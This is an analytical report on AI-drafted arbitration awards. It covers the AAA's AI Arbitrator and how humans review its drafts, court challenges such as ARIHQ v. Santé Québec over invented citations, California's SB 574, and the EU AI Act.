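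The arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, edits the list of key issues and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. This may be the arbitrator's best chance to catch an omission, because an issue missing from the list will probably be missing from the draft too, where it is harder to notice. For example, if the system has listed late notice but not waiver (whether the contractor gave up its right to timely notice), the arbitrator can add waiver.

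The system is then designed to analyse each issue and let the arbitrator comment on the analysis before it drafts the award. The July release notes list a defect that had let arbitrators move on to the sums before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and another that had let the software use an incomplete analysis of an issue.

The draft award cites the documents in the file. The arbitrator can check whether each citation supports the sentence it is attached to and whether the sums add up. The arbitrator must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

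### What only the arbitrator can catch

Suppose the draft rejects the $80,000 claim because the site manager had no authority to waive the notice period, but overlooks a clause that names him as the contractor's representative. The subcontractor would spot the mistake at once. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see neither the draft nor the analyses of the key issues. They learn the reasoning only from the signed award, which the arbitrator can no longer change, so only the arbitrator can catch an error in legal reasoning or in weighing the evidence in time to correct it.

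The AAA could show both parties the draft and give them a few days to comment. This would expose overlooked clauses and show how much the arbitrator changed. But the losing side would use the comments to reargue the whole case, which would use up some of the time saved. For a small claim, the AAA could limit comments to one page listing documents or arguments that the draft leaves out.

The arbitrator can ask an AI assistant about the case file, but this is a weaker check than reading the contract. In July, the AAA fixed a fault that had made the assistant give the same answer about different documents. Even without that fault, the assistant may misread a clause in the same way as the software that drafted the award.

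Other faults were still open in July. The case highlights page could wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement, and the case summary or the analysis of the key issues could be missing. The AAA asked users who noticed these problems to contact it so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything. Parties can report a missing summary, but they can't tell when the analysis is missing because they never see the screen it appears on.

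How closely the arbitrator must review the draft is disputed. An intellectual property lawyer writing on Mondaq in March 2026 objected that the AAA had published no firm guidance on this. The AAA's general guidance from March 2025, as summarised in Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), requires arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision. But an arbitrator who checks every source the draft cites could still miss the clause about the site manager, because the draft doesn't cite it. To find it, the arbitrator would have to read the whole contract.

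*The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment*, an essay on the AAA's website, rejects the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts. It predicts that they will be extra vigilant because they will know they are part of an important experiment. The critic on Mondaq asks what will happen when the volume of cases makes the work routine. Both could be right, in which case the first few awards would give too favorable a picture of later review. Vigilance may also not be enough, because a first figure or verdict strongly anchored people in the experiments described earlier.

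Some of the arbitrators know the system well. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes how he and other construction lawyers tested its outputs during 2025, examined the logic of each step and saw their feedback incorporated week after week. The AAA's page now lists him as one of nine human arbitrators. His experience should help him recognise the software's typical mistakes. But he also writes that the process turned his scepticism into trust, which is less reassuring in a reviewer, since the sceptical participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught more errors.

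### Cases kept with people from the start

On a platform, software escalates a case to a human after examining it. The AAA does most of this sorting in advance by limiting the kinds of dispute that can enter the procedure.

| Condition | Disputes that stay with people |
|---|---|
| Two parties | An owner, a contractor and a subcontractor blaming one another for a delay |
| Documents only | Two managers giving conflicting accounts of a conversation |
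| Construction | Employment, insurance and most other disputes |
| Money claims only | A demand that the contractor finish the building |
| Consent of both sides | Any dispute in which one party wants an ordinary arbitration |

The AAA doesn't offer binding awards through the platform in California, and it considers the system unsuitable for complex or subjective cases. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* describes the eligible disputes as low-value.

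The ban on live witnesses is sensible because it removes cases in which a decision-maker has to judge whether someone is telling the truth. However, a dispute can depend on credibility even when all the evidence is on paper. If the site manager signs a statement that he never authorised the extra beams, and the subcontractor's foreman signs one saying that the manager did, somebody still has to decide whom to believe.

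This kind of filter selects cases by type of dispute, not by difficulty. It is simple, and it works even when the model is wrongly confident because it doesn't use the model's confidence. But it can't detect an unusual legal question in an ordinary-looking $80,000 claim. The rules allow a later transfer to ordinary arbitration if both parties agree or the AAA decides that the case doesn't fit. The rules don't let the arbitrator order a transfer, so an arbitrator who finds the case unsuitable would have to persuade the AAA or write the award largely from scratch.

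The need for consent also filters cases, though less predictably. A party whose case depends on a persuasive witness will probably refuse, and so may a party that benefits from delay. The remaining cases should be easier than average to decide on paper. Even if reviewers rarely changed the drafts in these cases, that would be weak evidence of how the system would perform on the disputes that human arbitrators now decide.

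### Training and claimed savings

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

Past awards are a good guide to how arbitrators organise and explain a decision. They are a less certain guide to what is correct, because an award records the reasons its author chose to give, and no appeal court reviewed whether it was right. A model that reproduced these awards perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. The number of awards is also modest for a field that includes late payment, defects, delay and extra work under the laws of 50 states. Spread evenly, they would amount to about 30 per state.

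The AAA claims that the procedure is 20% to 25% faster than its ordinary documents-only arbitration and at least 35% cheaper. It first published these figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing", so they can't have come from real disputes decided under the procedure. On its current page, the AAA attributes the same time savings to "early results" and advertises cost savings of up to 45%. Gowling WLG reports that the AAA estimates savings of 20% to 35% in time and 30% to 50% in cost.

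It also isn't clear which costs the AAA means. If the figure refers only to the $2,500 fee, the comparable ordinary arbitration would cost roughly $3,850 to $4,550. For most parties, this difference would matter less than legal fees, and a lawyer still has to prepare the submissions.

Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president at the time, made a larger claim in *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, an interview published by McKinsey, which had helped build the product. She expected cases to finish at least twice as fast, while the interview's introduction gives a figure of at least 20%. The lower figure is easier to believe because drafting the award faster doesn't shorten the time allowed for submissions. The contractor has ten business days to respond to the claim, and the three main submissions can take another 30, for a total of eight weeks.

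### What a tenfold caseload would mean

McCormack said in the interview that the AAA handles about half a million cases a year and could handle ten times as many with the new tool. She gave no figure for how much time arbitrators would spend on each. It depends on how far the number of arbitrators grows with the caseload:

time per case = present time × growth in arbitrators' total hours / growth in caseload

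Suppose an arbitrator now spends ten hours on a documents-only case. If the caseload grows tenfold and the arbitrators' total hours stay the same, each case gets one hour. If their total hours triple, each case gets three. Keeping ten hours per case would require ten times the total hours, and then the software would not have helped each arbitrator decide more cases in the same time.

One hour is very little time to review the dispute over the steel beams. The arbitrator would have to read the contract, both sides' submissions and the email, approve the list of issues, check the analysis of each one and review the draft. With so little time, the arbitrator would have to rely on the summaries and would probably miss a clause that the draft had overlooked.

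The savings claimed today imply a much longer review. If the whole 35% to 45% came from arbitrators' time, a case that took ten hours would still take 5.5 to 6.5. The $2,500 fee also limits the arbitrator's hours, since it pays for both the arbitrator and the AAA's administration. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, the full fee would cover a little over six hours of the arbitrator's time, and less once administration is deducted.

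The tenfold aim may not put this much pressure on reviewers. Many disputes settle before anyone writes an award, and some of the extra capacity could come from automating the work of the AAA's case managers. The AAA also tells its arbitrators that more cases will mean more work for them. Still, the aim conflicts with careful review unless the AAA recruits many more arbitrators or sets a minimum standard for what each must read. The AAA could report the median time arbitrators spend on a case, as well as the time parties wait for an award.

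### The record since March 2026

No award had been issued by March 2026, which Quinn Emanuel attributes partly to the need for both parties to agree. The Mondaq critic, who has practised law for more than 20 years, couldn't recall any dispute in which both sides wanted to arbitrate. A party that doesn't want to arbitrate at all is unlikely to agree to a new form of arbitration.

The AAA does not appear to have announced a first award since then. Its July release notes mention that parties may get duplicate emails after a final award, but this could have come up in testing. The AAA had planned to admit other industries and higher-value claims during 2026, and Lerner still expected new types of dispute later in the year. In October, according to its page, the AAA still offered the procedure only for two-party construction cases decided on documents. Law360's *American Arbitration Association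 CEO Departs After 3 Years* reports that the organisation's president was due to step down on 2 October, with an interim successor. The timetable may therefore change again.

The AAA has also published no figures on how often arbitrators change drafts. A single rate would be hard to interpret, because it would count correcting a firm's name the same as reversing the outcome. A useful report would count changes to wording, sums, reasons and outcomes separately. The platform could record these changes automatically by comparing each draft with the signed award, without revealing anything about the parties.

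### The Resolution Simulator and similar services

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same analysis to produce a simulated decision from one party's documents. The AAA's own announcement limits it to construction disputes, while the version it released through PR Newswire also includes commercial disputes. By July, users could choose between an arbitration and a simulation after logging in.

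American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns against confusing the two products. The rules also allow an advisory award, which makes three options:

| | Who takes part | Human arbitrator | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding AI-led arbitration | Both parties | Reviews and signs | A court can enforce the award |
| Non-binding AI-led arbitration | Both parties | Reviews and issues an advisory award | The parties agree not to cite it as evidence elsewhere |
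| Resolution Simulator | One party | None has to sign | Information for the user |

The Simulator's output needs no signature because the tool only predicts outcomes, but a prediction can still end a dispute. If it predicts that the steel subcontractor will lose, the firm may drop its $80,000 claim, and no arbitrator will see the overlooked clause. A prediction based on one side's documents can also be too optimistic, since the user may leave out the contractor's best evidence. A careful user would write the strongest case for each side before running the Simulator.

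Lerner suggests that parties use the Simulator for a trial run of their documents and write submissions that are easy for an AI system to read. This is sensible advice for one client, but a firm that can afford repeated trials could use them to learn which phrasing gets better results from the software. If the same software later drafts the award, the arbitrator has to notice when an argument succeeded because of how it was presented. The Mondaq critic similarly worries that AI arbitration could favour wealthy parties who can study how the machine responds.

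Few institutions other than ADR Chambers, with its aiADR service, offer anything comparable to the AAA's system. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the AAA's system as the first that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce have issued guidance on using AI but don't offer an AI arbitrator. The rules of other leading bodies, including the International Chamber of Commerce, contain no express provisions on AI.

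### Experiments with AI as the judge

Some researchers have asked AI models to decide legal cases and compared the results with judges' decisions. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

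Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Law students in the same experiment had decided more like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and gives little weight to other considerations.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested the newer GPT-5 with an experiment that others had run on 61 federal judges, who had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

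This is an advantage if a decision is meant to apply the law. Two subcontractors with the same contract and the same evidence should get the same result, even if one owner is more likeable. The advantage would matter more in arbitration than in court, because a party usually can't appeal an arbitrator's legal error.

But the experiments can't show how much of the judges' deviation was error. Some of it may have been favouritism or haste, and some a deliberate effort to avoid an unjust result. The seven-day notice rule, strictly applied, defeats the subcontractor's claim even though the contractor told it to go ahead. The doctrine of waiver addresses this, so a good formalist can still reach a fair result if someone raises it. Where the law has no such exception, the parties may want a person who can see that the rule fits the case badly, or they may have chosen a written contract to avoid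 that discretion.

Neither experiment tested a judge reviewing an AI draft. If arbitrators resemble the federal judges, they might improve a draft that applies a rule too rigidly, but they might also change a correct draft out of sympathy for the losing party. This second kind of change would raise f, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. A construction dispute also requires someone to establish the facts from a messy file, which neither simulated case tested to the same extent.

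The choice of model can matter as much as the choice between a model and a person. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and platforms. They agreed on 88. In ten of the other 11, Opus 4.7 ruled for the consumer and Opus 4.8 ruled for the platform. In the remaining dispute, the results were reversed.

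The platforms' success rate rose from 86% to 95%, and the number of consumers who won fell from 14 to five. The newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly and consistently, requiring claimants to prove their case from the documents. That could be more legally accurate, or it could be unfair to people who rarely keep good records. The comparison can't settle which, because it doesn't include an independent judgment of who should have won.

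The AAA rules in force when a party files a case govern that case, but they don't mention the version of the model. A company could agree to AI-led arbitration in a contract and, two years later, face a system that treats missing documents much more harshly. An arbitrator who sees one draft at a time could easily miss the change, since each draft might look reasonable. To detect it, the AAA would have to run the old and new versions on the same closed cases and have arbitrators judge those with different results.

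## What an arbitrator may not hand over to AI

If an arbitrator signs an AI draft without checking it, a court may annul the whole award, because the parties appointed that person to decide. The Quebec Superior Court annulled an award for this reason in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). This seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

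### An award with invented authorities

Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults under agreements with a Montreal public health body, now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but received no payment. ARIHQ, the association representing such providers, had negotiated an agreement that allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement. The health body gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ sent the notice in August 2024. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late, a month after a half-day hearing.

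Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award violated public policy. Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts that change the legal time limit for bringing a claim, here three years, and they said the 90-day rule did that. The court rejected this argument. A court may not correct an arbitrator's legal errors, even about a rule of public policy, unless the outcome conflicts with fundamental principles. This outcome didn't, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave a builder 120 days to give notice of a claim.

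They also argued that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure by letting AI do part of his job. In his analysis, he relied on an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The award's other citations appeared only where he summarised the parties' positions. According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, neither side had raised the invented authorities, so the parties had no chance to expose them before he signed the award.

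Santé Québec objected that no expert had shown that AI was used. The court answered that civil cases require only proof on a balance of probabilities. It concluded from the false references that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The Quebec Superior Court found that this broke the agreed procedure because the parties had to choose from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to a decision by the one they chose. The court also said that writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression sometimes discovers that it was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects their opinion and nobody else's. They can still use research assistants, clerks and translators if they keep control of the reasons.

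The court stressed that neither the use of AI nor a false citation automatically voids an award. A judge has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the proceedings and how much it affected the award. An award could stand if AI's role was minor or the error concerned a side issue.

The finding that the breach probably affected the outcome is the weakest part of the judgment. The court reasoned that an arbitrator who had checked his authorities might have changed his mind. But the court had just explained that a real Court of Appeal decision supported a similar notice rule. Another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, though, so the result wasn't certain. An appeal court could have settled the matter by deciding whether the claim was late, but a court hearing an annulment case can't examine the merits. This limit protected the award from the public-policy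 argument, but it also meant that the court couldn't save the award by finding that the arbitrator had reached the right result.

The false citations are also stronger evidence that the arbitrator failed to check them than that AI chose the outcome. A comment posted under his name below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) says that he wrote the entire award alone and afterwards added suggested references without formally validating them. Nothing confirms that he posted it, and the court had no evidence of this account. If it is true, he decided the case himself and failed only to check the citations, and knowing this might have changed how the court weighed the breach.

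The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Five years after first asking for the money, Osman has another chance at a human decision, but the new arbitrator may also find that the notice was late. No report of an appeal had appeared by early October 2026.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

The argument is much harder to make without invented cases, as an American case shows. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration administered by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) against Valve, which runs the computer game marketplace Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court to vacate the award, claiming that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. His two grounds under the Federal Arbitration Act were misconduct and exceeding the arbitrator's powers, according to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC),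 a non-profit that promotes arbitration in technology disputes.

The evidence in the table comes from SVAMC's account, Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025).

| LaPaglia's evidence | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the holidays | He had drafted much of it earlier |
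| He allegedly wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands | He hurried without using AI |
| He allegedly said he used AI to write articles | He didn't use it for awards |
| The award contained untrue facts that were not in the record | He made mistakes or looked things up himself |
| ChatGPT considered the award likely to be AI-generated | The chatbot guessed wrong |

The facts from outside the record are the most useful item. If they influenced the decision, LaPaglia had no chance to answer them, and it hardly matters whether they came from an AI system or a search engine. The chatbot's opinion is the least useful because a court can't check how the chatbot reached it.

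In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without weighing this evidence. The Federal Arbitration Act alone doesn't give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions, so a petitioner needs another basis, such as a large enough dispute between citizens of different states. The dismissal left open whether AI authorship alone can justify vacating an award in the United States.

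### How to challenge an award

The losing party can ask a court at the seat of the arbitration (the place whose arbitration law applies) to annul the award. Countries that follow the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for arbitration statutes, normally allow three months for this. The loser can also wait until the winner tries to collect in another country, then ask a court there to refuse enforcement under the New York Convention. A refusal blocks enforcement only in that country.

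Article 34(2)(a)(iv) of the Model Law and Article V(1)(d) of the Convention both cover procedures that departed from the parties' agreement. The Quebec provision closely mirrors them, so Wolters Kluwer expects the ARIHQ judgment to interest courts elsewhere. Those courts may apply stricter tests. Some ask whether the irregularity caused substantial injustice, and others require the challenger to show that the result would have been different. In Quebec it was enough that a party could reasonably believe a more careful arbitrator would have reconsidered, and Osman might well have lost under the strictest test.

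What counts as a departure also depends on what the parties agreed. Firms that choose the AAA's AI-led procedure accept that software makes a preliminary decision, so they can't object to the draft itself. But they have also agreed that an arbitrator will review it. Suppose the steel subcontractor loses because the draft left out the clause about the site manager. That omission alone is an error on the merits, which a court won't correct. To have the award annulled, the subcontractor would have to prove that the arbitrator never properly reviewed the draft.

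### Proving over-reliance without a false citation

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI in an award that has no obvious faults. Software that claims to recognise AI-written text offers limited help. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written awards and 10% of those written by people. If arbitrators use AI to write one award in five, 69% of the flagged awards are AI-written, which might satisfy a court that needs only a balance of probabilities. If they use it to write one in twenty, only 32% of the flagged awards are AI-written. A flag from the same detector could therefore be sufficient evidence in one field of arbitration but not in another.

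Even proof of who wrote an award doesn't establish who decided the case. Courts faced this problem with human assistants before AI. In the Yukos arbitrations, in which former shareholders of the oil company won more than $50 billion from Russia, Russia used linguistic analysis to argue that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the awards. The Hague Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this was no reason to annul them, because the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text. An arbitrator who accepts an AI draft could also claim to have taken responsibility for it. A court might answer that an assistant works under instructions and can explain a choice, while the arbitrator may have no idea why the software produced a draft favoring one argument.

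Records of the arbitrator's work would be better evidence. A platform can log when an arbitrator opened each document, how long the draft stayed on the screen and what the arbitrator changed before signing. If the arbitrator never opened the contract, the subcontractor has a strong case. The obstacle is the secrecy of deliberations. The Quebec court used it as a reason against delegation, but it also shields arbitrators from questions about how they reached a decision. The parties could agree in advance that a court may see the times and the number of changes but not the arbitrator's notes.

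Without such records, the risk of annulment falls mainly on arbitrators who leave false citations in their awards. Those who check every citation but let the software weigh the evidence will seldom leave proof of their reliance on AI. If newer models produce fewer fake cases, courts will have less evidence of over-reliance even if arbitrators rely on AI more.

### California's ban on delegation

California's governor signed SB 574 into law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first disclose it to the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. Such disclosure could have exposed the invented cases in Quebec before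 the award.

It is less clear whether the law allows an AI-drafted award that a person revises and signs. On a strict reading it doesn't, because choosing the key issues, analysing them and proposing a result are all parts of deciding. Software does these parts first, even if the arbitrator can rewrite the draft, and the AAA's own rules call the output a "preliminary decision". Daily Journal concluded that an earlier version of the bill would make the AAA's AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable", and Reed Smith also thought that arbitrations based in California could not use it.

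On a more lenient reading of "delegate", an arbitrator who reads the file, reaches a view and then uses or rejects an AI draft has kept the decision, much as a judge does when a clerk drafts an opinion. The disclosure rule gives this reading some support, because it assumes that arbitrators will use generative AI for something and covers only information from outside the record. An AI summary of the parties' own documents may therefore need no disclosure.

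The bill's history doesn't settle the question. Earlier versions also banned arbitrators from letting AI replace their independent analysis and made them responsible for the whole award "regardless of any use" of AI to assist with the decision-making process. These words implied that AI could assist with a decision, and the legislature removed them. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) had described the longer list as mostly different ways of saying "delegate", so the legislature may have only been removing repetition.

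The strict reading is safer for an arbitrator who signs the AAA's draft with few changes. The lenient reading is more persuasive for an arbitrator who has written down a provisional decision before opening the draft, because the software then gives a second opinion. The AAA doesn't currently offer binding awards through the platform in California, so the law affects its plans there more than its existing cases.

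SB 574 has no exception for parties who consent. California's Civil Code lets people waive a law that exists only for their own benefit, but not one with a public purpose, and a court would have to decide which kind this law is. The new section doesn't set a penalty or require courts to vacate an award. A losing party would probably argue that an arbitrator who delegated the decision had exceeded their powers, which is already a ground for vacating an award in California. An arbitrator who has joined the State Bar's voluntary certification programme could also face a complaint there.

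### The reasons for the law and the objections

Senator Thomas Umberg, who wrote the bill, argued that AI is improving fast but is "far from perfect" and needs safeguards in high-stakes work such as law. The committee's analysis cited a California lawyer who had filed a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations were invented, and a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods. The legislature passed the final version with no votes against it.

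These reasons mostly concern accuracy, which a duty to verify would address more directly. SB 574 imposes that duty on lawyers. For arbitrators, the legislature kept the ban on delegation but dropped a rule from the earlier text against assuming that a source exists when it can't be verified. An arbitrator could therefore break the law by delegating a decision to AI even if the result is accurate, while deciding carelessly without AI could be legal, at least under this section. The ban protects the parties' right to a human decision more than it reduces errors.

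The AAA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. It told the committee that the bill's safeguards could unintentionally impede innovation and the responsible use of new technology, and pointed to its own AI standards. The AAA has a commercial interest, but its objection has some merit, since a ban on delegating "any part" may discourage arbitrators from using even a tool that would help them find a clause they had missed.

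A party could also argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable, overrides the California rule. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Act displaces state rules that interfere with enforcing those agreements according to their terms. If two firms have agreed to an AI-drafted award, a state law against such awards arguably interferes with enforcing their agreement.

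California could reply that the section regulates how arbitrators behave and leaves the agreement to arbitrate intact. In Volt v. Stanford (1989), the Supreme Court let a state apply its own arbitration procedure where the parties had chosen that state's law. The federal argument is therefore stronger for a contract that specifies AI-led arbitration and doesn't adopt California's arbitration law. It is weaker if the contract doesn't mention AI, because the ban doesn't override anything the parties agreed to.

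### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than the validity of awards. Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same goes for AI intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction limits to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does. A provider outside the EU can also fall under the Act if people use its system's output inside the EU.

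Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. Software that translates exhibits or puts them in date order would probably qualify. A system that drafts the award would not, because it applies the law to the facts. A tool that lists the key issues is harder to classify, because it prepares material for the arbitrator's assessment, but the arbitrator may never consider an issue it leaves out.

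Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would make it harder to justify an interface that shows an arbitrator only a finished draft and a signature button.

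The Act doesn't clearly require a person to decide every dispute, though. The recital on justice states that the final decision must remain "human-driven", but a recital only guides interpretation. A breach of the Act also doesn't automatically annul an award. The losing party would still have to connect the breach to one of the usual grounds for annulment, such as a departure from the agreed procedure.

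Using a general chatbot raises a further problem, because its maker didn't intend it for legal decisions. Under Article 25, someone who gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider, with far heavier duties than a user has. The literal wording might cover an arbitrator who pastes a case file into a chatbot and asks who should win, although lawmakers were probably thinking of companies.

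The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, so for now arbitrators in the EU depend mainly on national arbitration law and guidelines.

### What the guidelines require

The main guidelines all require arbitrators to make the decision themselves, but they describe the forbidden act differently. The table draws on Mondaq's comparison of the arbitration guidelines and adds the rules Quebec's courts adopted for judges in September 2026, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

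| Guidelines | What people must keep |
|---|---|
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) | Their "decision-making powers" |
| SVAMC | Every part of their "personal mandate" |
| AAA and its international division | Their reasoned judgment and control of their own evaluation |
| Quebec courts, for judges | Legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence, the outcome and the reasons for it |

The CIArb and AAA wordings leave room for an AI draft if the arbitrator forms an independent view. The AAA needs that room because it also sells the AI-led procedure. SVAMC's wording is stricter, and the California legislature seems to have borrowed from it, since the disclosure rule in SB 574 follows SVAMC's guideline almost word for word. Wording that arbitrators can apply with common sense as professional advice can cause trouble in a statute, because a losing party will test every word.

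The Quebec courts have the most practical rules. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information within specified sources, but not to draft reasons or analyse the facts. A judge who used an AAA-style draft would plainly break these rules. They don't bind arbitrators, but the courts that adopted them include the Superior Court, which hears annulment cases in Quebec.

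Guidelines have no legal force by themselves, but they can gain it if the parties adopt them in their contract or the arbitrator includes them in a procedural order. A serious breach then also departs from the agreed procedure, and the loser can use it to seek annulment. Parties who care about human judgment could therefore list the tasks AI may do, rather than rely on a general ban that each side will later interpret in its own favour.

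### Awards with no human decision-maker

All these rules assume that parties want a person to decide, but some may not. Two businesses can already settle a dispute by tossing a coin or accepting an engineer's valuation. They know the dispute and bear the consequences, so it seems odd to forbid them to accept a capable AI system's decision.

Cost makes this argument stronger for small claims. Suppose an AI-only award costs $100 instead of the AAA's $2,500, but the chance of a wrong result rises from 5% to 8%. On a $10,000 claim, the extra risk costs an average of $300 and the parties save $2,400. The two amounts are equal for an $80,000 claim, and for larger claims the human arbitrator is worth the money. For a $3,000 claim, the realistic alternative to an AI-only award may be no decision at all, since few people would spend $2,500 to recover $3,000.

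This reasoning requires real consent, which is doubtful when a company puts the clause in its standard terms. A consumer or employee rarely reads it, can't negotiate it and may not have a dispute until years later. The company may also see hundreds of results from the same system and learn how it decides, while the other party sees one. The argument from autonomy is much stronger when two businesses choose the procedure after their dispute has begun.

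Opponents also ask who would be accountable. A human arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest, and a party can seek the arbitrator's removal for bias. But arbitrators in many countries are largely immune from claims for damages over their decisions, and nobody can appeal an ordinary mistake. A provider of AI awards could offer some substitutes, such as published error rates, a fixed model version and liability for software faults. The arbitrator's independence would be harder to replace, because the provider controls the system and depends on the companies that send it cases.

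Public confidence is a further concern. The Quebec Superior Court warned that people may lose trust in justice if they believe an opaque machine has made a decision. Arbitration is private, but the winner can ask public courts to seize the loser's assets, so the public has some stake in how arbitrators decide. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, even minimal human review was generally enough to make a decision seem as fair as one made by a person. If confidence were the only aim, a token signature would be enough, so this argument also needs evidence that the person contributes to the decision.

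Enforceability is the most immediate obstacle. The Model Law requires arbitrators to sign the award. Dutch law and the French rules for domestic arbitration allow only natural persons to act as arbitrators. The New York Convention doesn't define an arbitrator as human, and parties who agreed to an AI decision could hardly object that the procedure departed from their agreement. But a court could hold that the AI's decision isn't an award or that enforcing it would violate public policy. The winner would carry this risk, because the loser has every reason to object once it knows the result.

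The parties could avoid the term "award" and promise in a contract to pay whatever the system decides. If the loser refused, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract, and a judge could examine whether the clause was fair. This would respect the choice of two willing businesses and keep a human decision available, but the winner would lose the quick enforcement that makes arbitration attractive, particularly against a company abroad. Gabriel and Latzel propose an appeal to a human arbitrator, which would keep more of that advantage if national law recognised the AI's decision as an award. The parties would pay for a human arbitrator only when one of them appealed.
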